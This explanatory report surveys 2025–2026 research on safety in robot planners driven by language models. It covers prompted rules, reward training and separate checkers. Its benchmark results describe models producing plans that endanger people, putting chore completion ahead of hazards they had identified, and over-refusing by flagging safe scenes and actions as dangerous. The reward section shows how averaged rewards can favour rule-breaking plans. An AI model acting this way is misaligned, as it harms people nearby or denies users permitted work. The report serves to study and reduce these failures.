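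The robot's software gives the language model a prompt containing the instruction, a description of the surroundings, the actions the robot can perform and often a worked example. The model then writes a list of actions, such as "go to the chute, empty the waste, go to the laboratory". A parser checks that every line names an action and objects defined in the robot's software, and a controller runs a ready-made skill for each line. Some planners have the model write the whole plan at once. Others request one action at a time and add the robot's new observations to the prompt before requesting the next.

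Language models can also solve some problems that are too large for conventional search. *SafeGen-LLM* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and two conventional planners on 48 block-stacking problems, with a limit of 300 seconds per problem. GPT-5.2 solved all 48 in about 102 seconds each, while the conventional planners solved 22 and 13.

However, a language model chooses its words by learned probabilities and does not check the plan against a list of rules. A dangerous plan may be unlikely, but nothing rules it out. The designer can add safety in three places, shown here for the rule that the robot must never enter the sterile room with waste:

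| Place | What the designer does | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | adds the rule as a sentence | the model breaks the rule less often |
| Training reward | gives plans that break the rule a lower score during training | the model breaks the rule less often, even with a short prompt |
| Checker | has a separate program trace each plan and reject any that breaks the rule | no accepted plan breaks the rule, if the program's picture of the world is right |

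Only the checker enforces safety rules as hard limits, and it can do so only for rules that somebody has written down and the robot's sensors can verify. If the sensors can't distinguish a bag of waste from a bag of laundry, the check depends on whoever loaded the bag to identify it correctly.

### Rules in the prompt

*SPOC* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) measured how much stating the rules helps. The simulated robot has one arm and must search a house for the objects it needs. Each of the 25 tasks combines an ordinary chore with one that has a safety rule, such as closing a tap within three steps of opening it. A task counts as a safe success only if the robot finishes it and breaks no rule. The table gives percentages averaged over three runs.

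| Model | Safe success, rules stated | Subgoals reached, rules stated | Safe success, rules unstated | Subgoals reached, rules unstated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 28.0 | 43.7 | 1.3 | 27.9 |
| GPT-5 mini | 24.0 | 38.6 | 0 | 21.0 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 20.0 | 30.3 | 0 | 12.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 13.3 | 22.3 | 0 | 15.6 |

The zeros are partly an effect of the test, because no model could guess an unstated three-step deadline. Ordinary planning failures also lowered the rates when the rules were stated. When Kim and colleagues let GPT-5 mini go straight to objects it had not seen and ignore the limits of having one arm, its rate of safe success rose from 24 to 45 percent.

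An older benchmark, *SAFEMIND* (2025), found the same contrast at a higher level. GPT-4o followed stated rules in 89.7 percent of tasks, but avoided harm in only 19.1 percent of the tasks where it had to notice the danger in a picture, such as a cat inside a microwave.

Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues (2026), in *CAPSafe*, tested newer and larger models, including Google's Gemini 3 Pro. They used 243 household tasks with an average of 12 potential hazards each, and every task had at least one safe plan. They compared a plain prompt with prompts that added written safety guidelines, examples of safe plans, and a final step in which the model reviewed its own plan. These are the percentages of tasks that each model finished safely:

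| Model | Plain prompt | Guidelines | Guidelines and examples | Guidelines, examples and review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35.8 | 67.5 | 76.1 | 78.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.9 | 44.9 | 53.5 | 63.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 25.1 | 43.2 | 53.1 | 48.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 16.1 | 18.5 | 37.0 | 36.4 |

A better prompt more than doubled the share of tasks Gemini completed safely, but over a fifth were still unsafe or unfinished. The prompt's guidelines summarised the hazards in the test. A hospital can't list every hazard in advance, so it would probably gain less from such a prompt.

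### Recognising a hazard and acting on it

Models often fail to act on dangers they can identify. *SafetyALFRED* (Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues, 2026) places hazards in simulated kitchens, such as a phone in a sink. One test required the model to identify what was dangerous in the scene. The other required it to choose the robot's next action during a chore and deal with any hazard before continuing.

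Gemini 2.5 Pro named 92.5 percent of the hazards and dealt with 60.1 percent when given both the image and a written description of the scene. With the image alone, it named 52.5 percent and dealt with 33.1 percent. Gemini was tested on only 100 examples because of cost. Qwen 3 VL 32B, an open model, named 57.2 percent with the description and dealt with 19.7 percent. In steps without a hazard, Qwen chose the expected action 80.7 percent of the time, so it could plan the chore well enough. Torres-Fonseca and colleagues conclude that the models put finishing the chore ahead of removing the hazard.

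They then had one copy of the model look for hazards and report them to a second copy, which made the plan. With this setup, Qwen dealt with 32.5 percent of hazards overall. Its rate rose from 0.7 to 71.1 percent for misused appliances but fell from 71.2 to 43.7 percent for fire hazards.

The newer Gemini 3 Pro shows a similar gap in CAPSafe. It recognised 99.2 percent of unsafe actions when Farag and colleagues showed them one at a time, but only 79.4 percent of its plans were free of hazards, even when it was given guidelines and examples. Part of this gap arises because a plan must avoid every hazard to count as hazard-free. With 12 hazards in a scene, a model that handled each one correctly 98 percent of the time would avoid all of them only about 78 percent of the time. This effect can't explain the results in SafetyALFRED, which scores the response to each hazard separately.

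### Planning skill and safety

*Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models that plan better also plan more safely, using 23 models. In each task, a formal rule defines when an action is dangerous. For example, putting a knife on a table is dangerous if a child is near the table. The model's input includes the child's presence but not the rule. A program then runs the plan and records whether it reaches the goal and whether it triggers a danger, so no other language model has to judge the result.

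The main comparison used 1,044 tasks that a panel of seven models had found hard. Gemini 3 Pro failed to produce a valid plan on only 0.4 percent of them, but between 28 and 29 percent of its plans were dangerous. GPT-5, at its highest reasoning setting, did best, but nearly one in five of its valid plans was dangerous. More than half of Claude Sonnet 4.5's valid plans were dangerous. Rates on ordinary tasks would be lower, because the test tasks were chosen for difficulty.

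To separate safety from planning skill, Zhang and colleagues also ran each plan with every action forced to work, and checked only whether it triggered a danger. Let *F* be the share of tasks with a valid plan and *I* the share that avoid danger in this forced run. The share of tasks solved safely, *S*, is then close to their product:

*S* ≈ *F* × *I*

For the open model Llama 3.1 405B, *F* is 52.5 percent and *I* is 52.0 percent, so the formula gives about 27 percent. For Llama 3.2 3B, *F* is 0.5 percent and *I* is 41.4 percent, which gives 0.2 percent. The larger model solves far more tasks safely, almost entirely because more of its plans work. Across 18 open models, a tenfold increase in size added 26.8 percentage points to *F* and only 4.5 to *I*.

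*I* was much higher, from 71 to 81 percent, for three commercial models that reason at length before answering: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. Reasoning alone doesn't explain the difference, because open models that reason stayed below 57 percent. Zhang and colleagues accessed the commercial models in November 2025. Later studies cover newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, but they use different tasks, so they can't show whether *I* has risen since.

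Privacy and social rules were especially hard to infer. In one task, a delivery robot interrupted a church service instead of waiting. Irrelevant actions also reduced safety. When Zhang and colleagues added up to 64 of them to the list, GPT-5 mini still produced valid plans almost every time, but its rate of safe plans fell by 22.9 points. A hospital robot with a long list of skills might have the same problem.

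### Training on verified plans

Fan and colleagues trained small open models to follow safety rules in four simple planning domains, such as stacking blocks and loading a ferry. They wrote the rules in a formal planning language, used a conventional planner to solve each problem, and kept only the plans that passed a checking program. The models first learned to imitate these plans.

In *SLoSa*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) kept a training problem only if the original plan broke the safety rule and another plan could satisfy it. Otherwise, a model can learn to reach the goal and ignore the rule. When they trained a model on plans made without safety rules, 80 percent of its plans that reached the goal broke a safety rule. With the selected problems, the figure was 0.8 percent.

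In both projects, a second stage of training used rewards. The model wrote several plans for the same problem, the checking program graded them, and training made the better ones more likely. SLoSa used these grades:

| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| Unreadable plan | −1 |
| Includes an action that is impossible at that point | −0.9 to −0.7 |
| Breaks a safety rule | −0.6 to −0.4 |
| Safe but misses the goal | −0.3 to −0.1 |
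| Safe and reaches the goal | 1 |

Within each range, a plan that gets closer to the goal scores higher. SafeGen-LLM also keeps the ranges separate, but scores safety violations lower than impossible actions.

For any single plan, this reward doesn't trade safety against the goal. A plan that breaks a rule scores at most −0.4, however close it gets, and a safe plan that misses the goal scores at least −0.3. But training raises the average reward, and averages do allow a trade. In SLoSa, a safe plan that makes no progress scores −0.2. Suppose the model could instead write a plan that succeeds with probability *p* and otherwise breaks a rule, scoring −0.5. The risky plan has the higher average when

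*p* − 0.5(1 − *p*) > −0.2

which holds whenever *p* is above 0.2. The reward can therefore favour a plan with almost an 80 percent chance of breaking a rule over one that safely achieves nothing. The training algorithm rescales rewards within each group of plans, so the exact threshold will differ, but the same trade remains. Limits on an average allow a similar trade in reinforcement learning.

The trained models broke few safety rules. Fan and colleagues' best model, based on Qwen3-14B, solved 95.5 percent of 200 test problems and broke a rule in one. Given the same problems in ordinary language, it solved 84 percent and broke a rule in eight of the 200. Even at one unsafe plan in 200, a hospital robot that makes 50 trips a day would produce an unsafe plan every four days on average.

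Xu and colleagues compared their trained models with two newer commercial models given only a prompt. The table gives results as percentages of 200 test problems.

| Model | Safe and reaches the goal | Breaks a safety rule | Includes an impossible action | Other failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompt only | 26.5 | 0.5 | 73.0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, prompt only | 31.0 | 0 | 55.5 | 13.5 |
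| Qwen3-4B, trained | 70.5 | 0.5 | 25.0 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained | 76.0 | 0 | 22.0 | 2.0 |

The low rates of safety violations are misleading. The checking program looks for impossible actions before safety violations and stops at the first failure, so it never tested nearly three quarters of GPT-5.6 Sol's plans for safety. The models also had to answer without writing out their reasoning, which probably put the commercial ones at a disadvantage.

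### Separate checkers

A formal checker starts from the robot's current state, applies the effects of each action in turn and checks whether the plan follows the rules. The rules can be temporal-logic formulas like those used earlier for the sterile room. If a plan fails, the checker can report which step broke which rule, and the language model can write a new plan.

Such a loop works much better with a model that already plans well. Fan and colleagues' trained Qwen3-14B solved 97.5 percent of problems with one, in an average of 1.16 attempts. Before training, the same model solved 25 percent and needed an average of 4.13 attempts.

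Xu and colleagues also used a checker to screen plans for a real robot arm that stacked blocks. In 30 trials with their fully trained Qwen3-4B, the checker accepted 19 plans and rejected 11. The arm attempted only the accepted plans and completed 14 of them. The other five failed because the arm placed a block badly or could not reach the top of the stack, and the checker had no information about either problem.

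In the same set-up, another model translated photographs of the blocks and a description of the safety rules into the formal language. If the model left out a rule, the checker would approve plans that broke that rule. A designer can avoid this by having a person write the permanent rules once, so that the model translates only the goal and the current scene.

A designer can train a model to judge plans for hazards that nobody has written down. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *PlanGuard*, tested several models as judges on 1,992 plans, half of them unsafe. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 were each right about 80 percent of the time. A small model that Chen and colleagues trained for the task was right 87 percent of the time, with its errors split about evenly between safe and unsafe plans. If 50 of every 1,000 plans were unsafe, a judge with the small model's error rates would let about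 six of them through and block about 125 safe ones, so it could reduce risk but not enforce a hard limit.

Judging each step separately is less accurate than judging the whole plan, because the danger may come from a combination of steps. A plan might turn on a burner and then put napkins beside the stove, and each step looks harmless in the original scene. On 100 plans chosen to test this, half of them safe, the trained judge was correct 67 percent of the time when given the whole plan and 56 percent when given one step at a time. Chen and colleagues gave it only the starting scene in both cases. A formal checker updates the scene after every step, so it would detect the napkin hazard if it had a rule against flammable objects near a lit burner.

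### A library of written rules

Written safety rules are not hard limits if a learned model decides when they apply. *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a library of safety rules for tabletop tasks. A small model selects the rules that fit the task and the scene, and GPT-5.5 writes a plan with those rules in its prompt. A separate vision-language model, the inspector, then passes or fails the plan. If the plan fails, the inspector corrects the list of rules and GPT-5.5 writes a new plan.

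On 150 new combinations of task and scene, with 93 rules to choose from, the selector found only 37.5 percent of the rules that applied, and about 60 percent of the rules it selected were irrelevant. Picking the rules whose wording was most similar to the task found even fewer of the applicable rules, 24.3 percent. The inspector was much more reliable. It judged 90 to 97.7 percent of 390 plans correctly, depending on the model it used.

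In another test, the system worked through 50 scenes in groups of ten and learned from its corrections between groups. In successive groups, 30, 40, 20, 20 and 50 percent of the plans passed the inspector and were confirmed by a person to be safe and complete. The total was 16 out of 50, with no steady improvement. The robot does follow some rules effectively, for example by moving a pair of scissors out of the way before it reaches for a roll of tape. But a rule in the library doesn't make a plan safer if the selector leaves it out and the inspector fails to detect the omission.

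### What false alarms cost

Models that must check for danger often mistake safe situations for dangerous ones. In SafetyALFRED, nearly all the models reported hazards in more than half of the scenes with no added hazard. In CAPSafe, Gemini 3 Pro rejected 22.7 percent of safe actions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 21.4 percent and GPT-5 mini 16 percent.

Making plans safer lowers task success more in some models than in others. When Farag and colleagues had GPT-5 mini review its own plans, the share without hazards rose from 60.9 to 70.0 percent, but the share that reached the goal fell from 79.8 to 60.9 percent. The model finished fewer tasks safely than without the review. For Gemini 3 Pro, the same review lowered task success by only 3.7 percentage points, and safe successes rose slightly.

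A planner with more safety checks can also complete more tasks. In *SAFEMIND*, a GPT-4o planner that reasoned before each action was safe in 47.4 percent of cases and succeeded in 87.1 percent, with many false refusals. A version with separate checks on the task, the plan and each action was safe in 71.9 percent and succeeded in 93.8 percent. Its checks returned corrections as well as refusals, and it could look up safety knowledge that the first planner lacked.

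### When the checker rejects every plan

The system needs a rule for when to stop trying. Wu and colleagues' robot calls for human help after three failed inspections. Xu and colleagues also allowed three rounds in a test with their trained Llama model, and 22.5 percent of the problems ended without an accepted plan. The robot then does nothing, which is acceptable if it is working with blocks on a table but not if it is standing in front of a fire door. The designer has to choose a safe fallback and check that it is available before the robot starts.

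Even a long series of rejected plans doesn't prove that a task is impossible. Xu and colleagues tested only problems with a verified safe plan, so whenever the model ended a problem without a plan, it had missed a solution. An engineer should pass the same goal and rules to a conventional planner before loosening any rule. The robot can use any plan this planner finds. If the planner searches every possibility and finds none, the rules conflict, and somebody has to decide which one to loosen.
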